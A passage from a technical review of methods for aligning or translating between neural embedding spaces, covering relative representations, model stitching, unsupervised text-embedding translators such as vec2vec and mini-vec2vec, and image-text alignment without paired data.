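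| Good or bad, Japanese | 90.1 | 48.7 | 65.7 |

Ordinary vectors did about as well as guessing. Relative representations recovered much of the lost accuracy, but unevenly. The DBpedia score had a standard deviation of 21 points, and the Japanese score was only about 16 points above a coin toss.

Performance also fell more on fine distinctions than on broad ones. When a classifier trained on images encoded by one vision transformer was given images encoded by a smaller one, its F1 score fell from 91.9% to 84.3% on a task with 20 classes, but from 78.9% to 48.3% on ImageNet, which has 1,000.

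### Which anchors, and how many

In the language experiments, the anchors were English reviews and their machine translations. Moschella and colleagues also tried using 768 parallel sentences from Wikipedia as anchors, and the resulting scores were 78.5% for Spanish, 70.4% for French and 66.3% for Japanese. Anchors can therefore come from a different kind of text, as long as both encoders can represent it well.

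On the word vectors, Moschella and colleagues compared four ways of choosing anchors:

- at random
- by repeatedly taking the word farthest from those already chosen
- by taking the words nearest to the centres of clusters
- by frequency, skipping the 400 most common words

The results were similar. Choosing distant words gave the best ranks, but random choice was nearly as good and needed no computation. (Cluster centres can also serve as anchors when no pairs are known, as the next section explains.)

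The number of anchors mattered more. With a fixed image encoder, accuracy rose steadily as anchors were added. The largest losses in the image experiments occurred with decoders trained on RexNet, the only encoder whose dimensions outnumbered the anchors. With too few anchors, some of RexNet's information never reached the decoder.

### Learned anchors and whitened inner products

Random anchors can be redundant, and cosines are preserved only under rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. For instance, doubling the first coordinate of every vector in the toy example raises the cosine of cat and car from 0.28 to 0.75. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) addresses both weaknesses.

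Their anchors are weighted averages of many shared inputs. Training chooses the weights so that the anchors cover the data and point in different directions, and the same weights are used in every encoder's space. Averaging also reduces noise. If an encoder's errors in placing items are independent, an equally weighted average of n items has an error √n times smaller.

In place of the cosine, they use

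s(x, a) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

where μ is the mean of the encoder's vectors and Σ their covariance matrix. Subtracting μ removes any shift. To see what Σ⁻¹ does, suppose the second encoder's vectors are Mx + c for some invertible matrix M. Its covariance is then MΣMᵀ, and the score becomes

(x − μ)ᵀ Mᵀ (MΣMᵀ)⁻¹ M (a − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

M no longer appears, so any stretching it did has no effect. Carrington and colleagues found this same freedom in word2vec, whose training objective permits any invertible matrix. In practice, Svendsen and colleagues blend Σ with a multiple of the identity matrix to keep the calculation stable, so the invariance is only approximate.

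A classifier trained on RexNet scored 71.1% on images encoded by a small vision transformer with 300 random anchors and cosines. The new method raised this to 88.1%, compared with 90.3% for a classifier trained directly on the transformer's own vectors. A sentiment classifier trained on an English encoder improved from 68.6% to 92.0% on a French one. Svendsen and colleagues also matched sentences between small language models. Top-1 accuracy from GPT-2 to Google's Gemma 3 1B rose from 1.8% to 87.6%, although the sentences came from templates and were less varied than natural text.

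Both changes were necessary. Learned anchors helped little when the score was still the cosine, and the new score often did worse than the cosine when the anchors were random. The method also needs far more paired data. Its results on images levelled off at about 5,000 to 10,000 shared inputs, while the only baseline had 300. A Procrustes fit could use that many pairs too, and without that comparison it's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the extra pairs.

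### From relative representations back to ordinary vectors

A decoder that already exists expects ordinary vectors, and so does a database of stored embeddings. Relative representations can be converted back if there are enough anchors. Scale all vectors to length 1, and write the anchors' embeddings as the rows of a matrix A for the first encoder and B for the second. The relative representation of x is then r = Ax. The vector y that the second encoder would give the same input should satisfy By = r, and the least-squares solution is

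y = B⁺r = B⁺Ax

where B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of B. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, the doctoral thesis of Moschella's co-author Valentino Maiorca, devotes a chapter to this step under the name inverse relative projection.

In the toy example, with the second model's vectors back at length 1, car's relative representation (0.28, 0) gives the equations

−0.6y₁ + 0.8y₂ = 0.28
−0.8y₁ + 0.6y₂ = 0

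and the solution is (0.6, 0.8), the correct vector. If the spaces differ by exactly a rotation Q and the anchors span the whole space, then B⁺A equals Q. With fewer anchors than dimensions, the part of the vector outside their span is lost. So is its original length, which the cosines do not contain.

Anchors that are too similar make the conversion sensitive to errors. Cat and dog have a cosine of 0.96, so an error of 0.02 in one of car's two cosines moves the recovered vector by 0.07, compared with 0.02 if the anchors were perpendicular. A Procrustes fit on the same anchors avoids this amplification because an orthogonal map doesn't stretch vectors. The advantage of relative representations is that each side needs only its own embeddings of the anchors. This could be useful for passing hidden states between AI agents, which a later section considers.

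When only a few anchors are known, they can in principle be used to find more, by treating items with matching relative representations as new anchors. VecMap's self-learning loop improved its dictionary in a similar way. In 2023, Cannistraci and colleagues proposed a method for growing a small set of anchors, and Maiorca's thesis includes a chapter on it.

### A trained layer between two networks

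Relative representations leave both networks as they are and change the coordinates between them. An older approach trains a connection. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, wanted to know whether two image classifiers with different parameters had captured the same information. They proposed cutting both networks at some layer and joining the early layers of one (the sender) to the late layers of the other (the receiver) through a new stitching layer s:

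output = receiver_late( s( sender_early(x) ) )

They kept both halves fixed and trained only the stitching layer s, using labelled images, to make the output match the correct class. This layer is a bank of linear filters, too simple to classify images by itself. If the resulting "Franken-CNN" classified images as well as the original network, they considered the two representations equivalent.

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) defines a stitching penalty, which is the error of the best stitched network minus the error of the receiver on its own. For image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the penalty was at most about 3 percentage points at any layer. It was at most about 5 points when the sender had learned its features from ImageNet without labels and the receiver had learned with labels. An untrained sender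 gave a high penalty, particularly at later layers, which suggested that the stitching layer was not performing the classification itself.

Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another, whereas CKA can only show that they differ. For example, stitching in early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000. Bansal and colleagues also note that appending 1,000 random coordinates to every vector lowers CKA, although a stitching layer can give them zero weight. In one comparison of networks trained with and without labels, CKA varied from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points.

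They took these results as support for the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations. If that is true, translating between their embeddings should be easier.

### Scoring other layers above the layer itself

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves a bound on the error after stitching in terms of kernel alignment, the family of scores that includes CKA. So if two representations are similar enough by that measure, stitching should work. The Anna Karenina argument depends on the converse, that representations are similar whenever stitching works.

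Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023, *Model Stitching*) had found an early reason for doubt when they stitched a late layer of the sender to a much earlier layer of the receiver in small image classifiers and still got high accuracy. They suspected that the stitching layer was producing activations (the numbers a layer passes on) that differed from the receiver's usual ones but led to the same answers.

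Balogh and Jelasity (2024) tested this suspicion in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten ResNets and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then checked two expectations. Within one network, each layer should be more similar to itself than to any other layer. Between two networks of the same design, each layer should be most similar to its counterpart.

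They compared ordinary stitching, trained on the class labels, with direct matching. Direct matching ignores the labels and uses least squares to bring the stitching layer's output as close as possible to the receiver's own activations for the same image. The remaining distance measures how different the layers are. The table shows the percentage of times each method picked the right layer.

| Method | ResNet, same network | Transformer, same network | ResNet, two networks | Transformer, two networks |
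|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching trained on labels | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Direct matching | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 25.2 |
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |
| Guessing | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

In the transformers, label-trained stitching gave some other layer a higher score than the layer itself about three quarters of the time. Between two transformers, it did little better than guessing. Direct matching did less well, with 66.4% and 11.9% in the last two columns, when Balogh and Jelasity scored it by the stitched network's accuracy.

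To find out why, they trained a detector for each layer to distinguish activations produced by ordinary CIFAR-10 images from those produced by unrelated images. They then ran the detectors on the stitching layers' output. When the stitching layers had been trained on labels, most of their output was out of distribution, meaning unlike anything the receiver normally processes, and the detector could often separate it perfectly from genuine activations. This happened even for some layers stitched to themselves, where the stitching layer started as the identity map and only needed to stay that way. Training on labels rewards any activation that leads to the right class, including many unusual ones.

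When direct matching gave a high similarity, it mostly produced normal activations. It is also much closer than the other method to what a translator between embedding spaces has to do.

### Stitching random noise into a classifier

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that label-trained stitching can succeed even when the two networks have no information in common. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, and another to recognise the background colour behind random digits. They then trained the stitching layer on images in which each digit always appeared on the same colour. When stitched into the digit network, the colour network did better than the digit network alone at every layer tested.

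To rule out the possibility that information about shape had leaked through the colour network, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour and stitched it into a receiver that had seen only grey digits. The receiver scored 99% on its own digits. The stitched network was given only colour patches as input, and it scored 100% on the colours at every layer.

They then replaced the sender with random vectors. For each class they drew one vector, made thousands of noisy copies of it, and passed the copies to the stitching layer as if a network had produced them. This worked for both the digit classifier and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. At the last three of its six stitching points, the ResNet-50 classified the copies with 100% accuracy, compared with 76% for real photographs. At the first two points, accuracy stayed below 5%.

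Smith and colleagues favour the explanation that the representations were well clustered. Adding more noise blurred the clusters and lowered the accuracy. Geometry supports this explanation because an affine map can send ten cluster centres in general position to any ten points, including the wrong ones, if the space has at least nine dimensions. When Smith and colleagues stitched a network to itself but shifted all the labels by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8, the later layers still reached full accuracy.

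A failure to stitch is also ambiguous. Balogh and Jelasity regard it as good evidence that two representations differ, but Smith and colleagues point out that training may have failed to find a suitable map.

Zero-shot stitching with relative representations is less open to this objection. Nobody trains a layer between the new encoder and the decoder, so nothing can learn to send red patches to the digit 7. But a good classification score is still weak evidence that individual items match, because the class of an image can carry over without its identity. In the experiments of Svendsen and colleagues, random anchors with cosines gave F1 scores of 75% and 82% between two vision transformers on a 20-class task. Yet the mean reciprocal rank for finding the same image in the other space was 0.016, about what always ranking it 60th would give.

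### Functional latent alignment and identically represented inputs

Direct matching was an obvious candidate for a more reliable test, since it cannot win by producing unusual activations. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, examined it together with a method of their own, functional latent alignment. This trains the stitching layer to reproduce the receiver's activations at the stitch and at every later layer except the output. At each layer l it measures

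‖stitched activations − receiver's own activations‖ / ‖receiver's own activations‖

and it minimises the average over the layers. The aim is to penalise errors that affect the receiver's later processing and tolerate those that do not.

They trained a sender on CIFAR-10 photographs with added pixels whose colour revealed the class. It learned to rely on the pixels and did only slightly better than chance on ordinary photographs. Yet when they stitched it into a normal CIFAR-10 network, using photographs with the added pixels, the stitched network agreed closely with the normal one at the deep layers. This happened with label training, direct matching and functional latent alignment. A likely reason is that deep activations mostly encode the class, so matching them again means matching ten clusters to ten clusters.

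To fix this, they change the training images. For each photograph x, they start from random noise and adjust it until it produces almost the same activations in the sender as x does. The receiver may still process the resulting image x′ quite differently from x. They then train the stitching layer on the new images, with the receiver's response to x′ as the target, and test it on ordinary images. The stitching still works if both networks rely on the same features, because x′ then contains the features the receiver uses. Otherwise, the receiver's response to x′ is a poor guide to its response to x.

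With this change, agreement between the pixel-reading network and the normal one quickly fell to chance, while agreement between two normal networks with different seeds fell much less. The change also works with direct matching and functional latent alignment, but not with training on the correct labels, because that training never uses the receiver's response to x′.

The experiments cover only image classifiers, and the remedy requires running both networks on artificial inputs. Someone with only two collections of stored embeddings cannot do that, and words, unlike pixels, cannot be adjusted by tiny amounts.

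## How does translation between text encoders work with no paired texts?

Relative representations need inputs that both encoders have embedded. Anyone who has only a database of stored embeddings, and cannot run the encoder that produced them, has no such inputs. Two systems from 2025 learn a translation without them. vec2vec, which Jha and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference, trains neural networks against each other, much as MUSE did for words. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) instead groups similar texts in each space, works out which groups correspond, and fits a single matrix. It has proved more accurate than vec2vec and much more reliable.

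### The Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Jha and colleagues start from a collection of vectors that an unknown encoder, M₁, computed from unknown documents. They know roughly what kind of documents these are, for instance English text, and they can run a second encoder, M₂, on any text they like. This lets them build a second collection of vectors, but only from other texts.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the representations of different models converge as the models grow. Jha and colleagues expect a translation to exist because they conjecture a stronger version of this hypothesis, that networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data converge to a "universal latent space" even if their architectures and datasets differ. They also conjecture that this shared structure is enough to learn a translation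 without any pairs.

The second half of the conjecture makes it strong. Two spaces could have the same shape even if no practical algorithm could find the rotation between them. A working translator is therefore direct evidence for the strong version, at least for the encoders it connects. A failed translator is weaker evidence against it, because a better algorithm might still succeed.

### Adapters around a shared backbone

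vec2vec is made of small neural networks. Two input adapters, A₁ and A₂, convert the vectors of each encoder into latent vectors, the system's internal format. A shared backbone T processes latent vectors from either source. Two output adapters, B₁ and B₂, convert the result into ordinary vectors of the first or second encoder. Combining these parts gives four functions:

F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x))) translates from the first space to the second
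F₂(y) = B₁(T(A₂(y))) translates from the second space to the first
R₁(x) = B₁(T(A₁(x))) returns a vector to the first space
R₂(y) = B₂(T(A₂(y))) returns a vector to the second space

Each output adapter must work with latent vectors from either encoder, which pushes the two encoders towards a common format inside T. The adapters also let the two spaces have different numbers of dimensions.

### The job of each loss

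The adversarial training uses four discriminators. Two compare translated vectors with genuine vectors of the target encoder, one in each direction. The other two work on the latent vectors and are meant to make the output of T look the same whichever encoder the input came from. As in MUSE, this matches whole distributions of vectors but does not ensure that individual texts end up in the right place, so Jha and colleagues add three further losses.

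The reconstruction loss penalises information lost on the way through the latent space:

L_rec = average ‖R₁(x) − x‖² + average ‖R₂(y) − y‖²

The cycle-consistency loss requires that a vector translated to the other space and back should return to where it started:

L_CC = average ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖² + average ‖F₁(F₂(y)) − y‖²

The vector-space-preservation loss compares the dot products within a batch of B vectors before and after translation:

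L_VSP = (1/B²) Σᵢⱼ [ (xᵢ·xⱼ − F₁(xᵢ)·F₁(xⱼ))² + (yᵢ·yⱼ − F₂(yᵢ)·F₂(yⱼ))² ]

(The formula in the paper instead compares the dot products of one batch with those of the other batch after translation. Since the two batches contain unrelated texts, that version would favour a map that gives all pairs the same dot product. The version above fits the purpose of the loss.)

The toy example in the first section shows why the last loss matters. Suppose a map sends the first model's "cat" to the second model's "car", "dog" to "cat", and "car" to "dog". The translated vectors are then identical to the target vectors, so no discriminator can tell them apart. The inverse map returns every vector to its starting point, so the cycle-consistency loss is zero. But the map sends cat and dog, whose dot product is 0.96, to car and cat, whose dot product is 0.28. Over all nine combinations of i and j, the average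 squared difference between the dot products before and after translation is 0.32, compared with 0 for the correct map.

The full training objective adds the adversarial loss to a weighted sum of the other three. None of these terms uses a known pair.

### Five encoders, three of them built on BERT

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two disjoint sets of a million 64-token passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. To test the translators, they translated embeddings of other passages from the same source and ranked 8,192 candidates for each. The table gives top-1 accuracy, with each encoder's base network in brackets. An asterisk marks a pair of encoders that both start from BERT.

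| From | to Granite | to GTR | to GTE | to Stella | to E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite (RoBERTa) | – | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GTR (T5) | 0.99 | – | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| GTE (BERT) | 0.95 | 0.91 | – | 1.00* | 0.99* |
| Stella (BERT) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00* | – | 1.00* |
| E5 (BERT) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 1.00* | 1.00* | – |

The six scores with an asterisk are weak evidence for vec2vec, because the BERT-based encoders already match almost perfectly without translation. Translating from GTE to E5 with vec2vec worsened the mean rank from 1.00 to 5.19.

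The evidence comes from the other fourteen directions, where top-1 accuracy without translation is 0.00 and the mean rank is close to the 4,096 expected from guessing. vec2vec raises the average accuracy to 0.95 and brings the mean rank to 2.88 or lower in every direction. The four accuracies below 0.95 are all for translations between GTR and either GTE or E5.

For comparison, Jha and colleagues tested several optimal-transport algorithms on the easier task of matching two sets of embeddings of the same texts. The best algorithm still had a top-1 accuracy of 0.00 on the fourteen directions, with mean ranks between about 2,660 and 3,890. Most of these algorithms compare vectors across the two spaces directly, which cannot work when the coordinates are unrelated. Gromov-Wasserstein matching avoids this problem and had worked well for words, but it also failed here.

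Accuracy stayed high on tweets and fell sharply on medical records for most of these fourteen directions, which a later section examines.

### Qwen and CLIP

The five encoders are similar in size, with 109 to 278 million parameters, and all produce vectors of 768 numbers. Jha and colleagues also tried a much larger encoder, a 2025 Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and 2,560-number vectors. Among 1,024 candidates, top-1 accuracy was 0.92 from GTE to Qwen and 0.88 in the other direction. Training this translator took 20 days on an A100 data-centre GPU.

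CLIP was a harder case. Its text encoder was trained jointly with an image encoder, so its training objective differed from the others'. The test used only text and again had 8,192 candidates.

| Other encoder | Top-1 to CLIP | Mean rank | Top-1 from CLIP | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 0.35 | 227 | 0.72 | 4 |
| Stella | 0.31 | 287 | 0.61 | 23 |
| GTR | 0.13 | 711 | 0.27 | 155 |
| E5 | 0.01 | 2,568 | 0.01 | 1,692 |
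| GTE | 0.00 | 3,233 | 0.00 | 2,679 |

The failure with GTE was probably a search failure, in which the right map exists and scores best on the objective, but the algorithm does not find it. GTE and CLIP seem to have enough structure in common, because GTE's vectors match Stella's almost perfectly, and Stella's can be translated to and from CLIP's with some success. Translating from GTE to CLIP through Stella should therefore work better than the direct translator did.

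### Three successful runs out of fifteen

The search for a translator often failed, even between ordinary text encoders. Jha and colleagues trained translators for one pair of related encoders and one pair of unrelated encoders, running each pair from 15 random starting points for 10 epochs (passes through the data). For the related pair, 14 of the 15 runs reached at least 80% top-1 accuracy, compared with only 3 of 15 for the unrelated pair.

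The main results come from the best of several initialisations. If one in five runs succeeds, ten runs will include at least one success 89% of the time, but each full run takes one to seven days on a GPU. Choosing the best run is also a problem for someone with a stolen database, who has no texts with known embeddings on which to compare runs. Jha and colleagues had such texts, but they do not say which criterion they used.

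This instability also makes it hard to interpret the ablations, in which they removed one part of the system at a time. The ablations used translation from GTE to GTR, where the complete system has a top-1 accuracy of 0.91 and a mean rank of 2.64.

| Removed | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| Vector-space-preservation loss | 0.00 | 4,197 |
| Cycle-consistency loss | 0.00 | 3,941 |
| Discriminators on latent vectors | 0.00 | 3,897 |
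| Both of the first two losses | 0.00 | 3,365 |
| Tuning of the training settings | 0.00 | 4,012 |

Jha and colleagues conclude that every component is critical. However, they count 25 fully trained translators, and the other experiments account for 20 of them, which appears to leave one run for each ablation. If the full method succeeds in one run out of five, five runs of it would all fail about a third of the time. The conclusion is still plausible for the vector-space-preservation loss, given what the other losses leave unconstrained. Confirming it for the other components would require repeated runs.

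Accuracy also depends on the amount of data. With a million GTR embeddings, top-1 accuracy was 0.92 with either a million or 500,000 GTE embeddings, 0.81 with 50,000, and 0.01 with 10,000. Even with 10,000, the mean rank was 1,462, so the translator had still learned something.

### mini-vec2vec: matching clusters

Dar suspected that a linear map would be enough, which would make adversarial training unnecessary. Unlike two vocabularies, two disjoint sets of passages contain no true matches, but they cover the same broad subjects. If both sets come from Wikipedia, each will have a group of passages about sport and another about medicine. mini-vec2vec uses these groups as reference points.

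It first subtracts the average vector from each collection and rescales every vector to length 1. Then it divides each collection into 20 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that alternates between assigning vectors to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its vectors. Each collection has about 26,000 texts, so a cluster contains about 1,300 on average, and the peculiarities of individual texts largely cancel out in its centre.

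The next task is to find out which centres correspond. Let S be the table of cosines between the centres in the first space, and S′ the table for the second. mini-vec2vec looks for the matching π that solves

maximise over π: Σᵢⱼ Sᵢⱼ S′_π(i)π(j)

This is a quadratic assignment problem, like the one Grave and colleagues used for words, but with 20 items instead of 2,500. The algorithm starts from a random matching and swaps two centres at a time for as long as this raises the score. It does this 30 times and keeps the matching with the highest score.

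mini-vec2vec now uses the matched centres as anchors. It computes a relative representation of each text from the 20 centres in that text's own space, taken in matching order. Because a single clustering may be poor and some centres may be matched wrongly, it repeats the clustering and matching 30 times and joins the resulting representations into one list of 600 numbers per text. The correct matches all indicate the same neighbours for a text, and the wrong ones mostly add noise.

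Then it constructs pseudo-pairs to stand in for the missing true pairs. For each source text, it finds the 50 target texts with the most similar relative representations and averages their ordinary vectors. A passage about childhood asthma, for example, might have neighbours about lung diseases and inhalers. None of these texts is the passage's true partner, but their average lies near where the partner would be. A Procrustes fit to the pseudo-pairs gives the first version of the map, W.

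### Refining the map

The first W is rough. For encoders with different base networks, the average cosine between a translated vector and its correct target is only 0.22 to 0.38. Two kinds of refinement improve W.

The first kind translates 10,000 randomly chosen source vectors with the current W, averages the 50 nearest target vectors of each, and runs a Procrustes fit on these new pairs. It then moves W halfway towards the result:

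W ← ½ W + ½ W_new

After 50 to 100 rounds, the cosines reach 0.48 to 0.59. Different starting maps for the same pair of encoders lead to nearly the same final cosine. Averages of orthogonal matrices are not exactly orthogonal, so the final map can shrink some directions slightly.

The second kind of refinement corrects larger-scale errors. It divides the source vectors into 500 clusters, translates their centres, and starts k-means in the target space from the translated centres. The source centres and the adjusted target centres then serve as pairs for one more Procrustes fit. Dar found that doing this once usually helped a little and that repeating it made the map slightly worse.

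### Data, cost and accuracy

The comparison below covers the fourteen directions between encoders with different base networks. Dar ran mini-vec2vec three times per direction and took the vec2vec figures from Jha and colleagues.

| | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the map | neural networks | one matrix |
| Texts per encoder | 1,000,000 | about 26,000 |
| Time per run | 1–7 days on a GPU | under 10 minutes on a CPU |
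| Top-1 accuracy | 0.82–1.00 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Mean rank among 8,192 | 1.02–2.88 | 1.01–1.10 |
| Results reported | best of several runs | average of three runs |

mini-vec2vec was less accurate in only two directions, from GTR to Stella and from Stella to GTR. Its largest gains were between GTR and E5, where vec2vec had been weakest.

Dar's final cosines of 0.49 to 0.60 are lower than vec2vec's 0.74 to 0.87, but the two sets of figures are compatible because Dar computed the cosines after removing the average vector, which accounts for roughly 30% to 70% of a vector's length. For example, if two vectors of length 1 share a component of length 0.7, and their remaining parts have a cosine of 0.5, the cosine of the whole vectors is 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.5, or about 0.75.

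The only failures Dar reports were between GTR and GTE. With 20 clusters, the method often settled on an inferior map. Using 30 clusters made this rarer, though it still happened when translating from GTR to GTE. In those cases, top-1 accuracy was still about 90% and the mean rank was 5 to 10. Dar could detect the problem because the test texts had known partners, but without such pairs nobody would know that these two encoders needed more clusters.

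### An independent rerun

Schnaus and colleagues retested both systems in 2026, along with GeoWarP, their own successor to mini-vec2vec. They used the same five encoders, with 250,000 Natural Questions passages on each side. They ran each method with five random seeds and reported the average rather than the best run, because a user without paired texts could not tell which run was best. Averaged over ten directions, FOSCTTM (0 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) was 0.4094 for vec2vec, 0.0003 for mini-vec2vec and 0.0000 for GeoWarP.

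Vec2vec did worse than its instability alone would explain. If one run in five were perfect and the rest were guesses, the average score would be 0.40, where lower is better. The actual average was 0.48 across the seven directions between different base networks. It was 0.25 among the BERT-based encoders, where Jha and colleagues had 14 good runs out of 15. The smaller training sets probably don't fully explain the gap, because Jha and colleagues got good results with 50,000 embeddings on one side. Differences in training time or settings may have contributed.

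The rerun confirmed mini-vec2vec's accuracy, with a mean rank below 2 in nine of the ten directions. The exception was again GTR to GTE, where the mean rank was 20.6. The standard deviation of 36.5 suggests that one or two of the five seeds did much worse than the others. GeoWarP had a mean rank of 1.1 in the same direction.

The main difference is a better algorithm for matching the cluster centres. To isolate its effect, Schnaus and colleagues compared several ways of finding a first map between GTR and GTE, without refining it.

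| Starting point | FOSCTTM |
|---|---|
| Sorted similarities, as in VecMap | 0.499 |
| Main directions of variation | 0.503 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein, random start | 0.455 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein, uniform start | 0.527 |
| 30 clusters, mini-vec2vec's matching algorithm | 0.070 |
| 30 clusters, GeoWarP's matching algorithm | 0.000 |

The first four methods come from work on words, and here they do little or no better than guessing. They try to match individual items, which have no partners here. Repeating the clustering also matters. GeoWarP's average was 0.103 with one round, and varied greatly between seeds, but was 0.0003 with 30 rounds.

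Schnaus and colleagues found that vec2vec generally performed close to chance on images and captions, while mini-vec2vec recovered part of the structure.

### Rotating one cloud onto the other

If the right map is close to a rotation, it may seem simpler to search for the rotation directly. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, do this. They scale all vectors to length 1, start from a random orthogonal matrix R, and adjust it step by step to maximise

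J(R) = average over i, j of exp(−θᵢⱼ² / 2σ²)

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between the rotated source vector Rxᵢ and the target vector yⱼ. The score is high when dense regions of one cloud lie on dense regions of the other. The constant σ sets how close two vectors must be to count as overlapping.

For pairs of identically designed image classifiers, this method worked almost as well as a Procrustes fit on 1,024 known pairs. On CIFAR-10, a stitched network classified 72.8% of images correctly, compared with 73.5% for the supervised fit. To get this result, Narayanaswamy and colleagues ran the search from 50 random starting points and kept the solution with the highest J. This selection needs no pairs, and in their experiments solutions with high J aligned the spaces well. For CLIP embeddings and fastText word vectors, however, the method often still needed anchors. The search is hard even when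 restricted to rotations, because a 768-dimensional rotation has almost 300,000 degrees of freedom. The mini-vec2vec method matches cluster centres first, so its search starts much closer to the correct alignment.

### What a linear map implies

Mini-vec2vec's success shows that the near-isometry assumption holds well enough for these five encoders. Once the average vectors are removed, a map very close to a rotation identifies the right text among 8,192 at least 96% of the time. vec2vec's neural networks could represent far more complicated relations, but the task did not require them, so when vec2vec failed on these encoders, it was probably because its search did not find a good map.

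The spaces are still far from identical. A centred cosine of 0.5 means the translated vector is 60 degrees away from the correct one. That is close enough to find the right passage because unrelated passages are mostly further away. Independent random directions in 768 dimensions, for instance, typically have cosines within 0.04 of zero. Among 8,192 passages drawn from all of Wikipedia, few will be about the same subject. A database full of near-duplicates would be a harder test.

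A good map between each pair of encoders does not prove that a universal space exists. vec2vec learns a new latent space for every pair it connects, and mini-vec2vec has no latent space. If a universal space exists, translating from encoder A to B and then to C should also give the same result as translating directly from A to C.

*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026), by Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla, tests something close to this on the brain responses of eight people looking at images. They first learned a rotation between each pair of people without paired data, then replaced these with one rotation per person into a common space. Top-1 accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.82 and mean rank improved from 2.70 to 2.11, which suggests the pairwise rotations were roughly consistent. When Schnaus and colleagues reran the benchmark and averaged over ten seeds instead of taking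 the best, mean ranks for individual pairs of people ranged from 7 to 115.

It is also uncertain how well these results carry over to newer text encoders. The 2026 rerun used the same five models, released between 2021 and 2024. *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared distances between texts in more recent encoders, including ones from Mistral and OpenAI. Distances in the two spaces were strongly correlated for texts close together (above 0.8 on one dataset), but the correlation fell almost to zero for texts far apart. If a single rotation related the two spaces, long distances would agree as well as short ones.

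Their own method avoids long distances. It describes each vector by its distances to many small sets of anchors, so that some will be nearby. Starting from 15 known pairs, it found more than 90% of the matching items between a Mistral and an OpenAI encoder on a collection of financial questions and answers. Because the method needs those pairs, the result is not direct evidence about unpaired translation.

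But the finding matters for mini-vec2vec, whose first step depends on similarities between distant cluster centres. Averaging over thousands of texts may keep these similarities consistent enough across encoders, even where the distances between individual texts differ. Running mini-vec2vec or GeoWarP on the encoders that Chen and colleagues used would settle this, and would take only ten minutes of computing per pair.

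## Can images and text be aligned without captions?

An image encoder and a text encoder have less in common than two text encoders because they learn from different kinds of data, and a caption such as "a dog on a beach" leaves out most of what a photograph shows. Connecting them usually requires a lot of paired data, such as the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP. But researchers have aligned the two without any pairs, first for the averages of ten classes and then for whole collections of photographs and captions.

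### Matching ten classes to their names

*It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* starts with a small version of the problem. For each of ten classes, such as cats or ships, the team averaged the embeddings of many photographs into one vector, and the embeddings of several phrases naming the class into another. They then looked for the matching between image and text vectors that made the distances among the image vectors agree best with those among the text vectors. This is a quadratic assignment problem, but ten classes allow only 3.6 million matchings, so a computer can check them all.

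Most of the 32 image encoders did better than guessing, which gets 10% of the classes right. How an encoder was trained mattered more than its size. DINOv2, which Meta trained on unlabeled photographs, did best. It matched 80% of the CIFAR-10 classes with one language model and, with another, all ten classes of CINIC-10, which has the same classes but sharper images.

In one CIFAR-10 test, the matching with the lowest possible objective value, 0.32, paired every class correctly. A common approximate solver reached 0.55, much closer to the minimum than the 1.81 average for random matchings, but it paired only 38% of the classes correctly.

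Accuracy fell as the team added classes, and beyond 40 they could no longer prove they had found the best matching. These larger tests also favored the method, because the team had used the true labels to select classes on which the two encoders agreed.

Computing class averages requires photographs already sorted by class. To avoid using any labelled images, the team grouped the CIFAR-10 photographs with k-means and matched the cluster centres to the class names. The best combination of encoders labelled 51.1% of the photographs correctly.

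### GeoWarP: aligning individual photographs and captions

GeoWarP, which Schnaus and colleagues released in October 2026, fits a map for individual images and texts. Their main tests use COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, each with several human-written captions. They trained on images from one half of the collection and captions from the other, so no training image had its true caption in the training data.

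Like mini-vec2vec, GeoWarP clusters both collections 30 times and matches the cluster centres each time, though with a stronger solver. It then proceeds differently:

1. Every image vector x and text vector y receive a score, the average of (x·a)(y·b) over all matched centres a and b. The score is high when the image lies near certain image clusters and the text lies near their partners.
2. GeoWarP uses these scores to match images and texts one to one, in blocks of 10,000, and a Procrustes fit to the matches gives the first map.
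3. It then draws 10,000 random images and 10,000 random texts, finds the best one-to-one matching under the current map, and refits the map. It does this 100 times.

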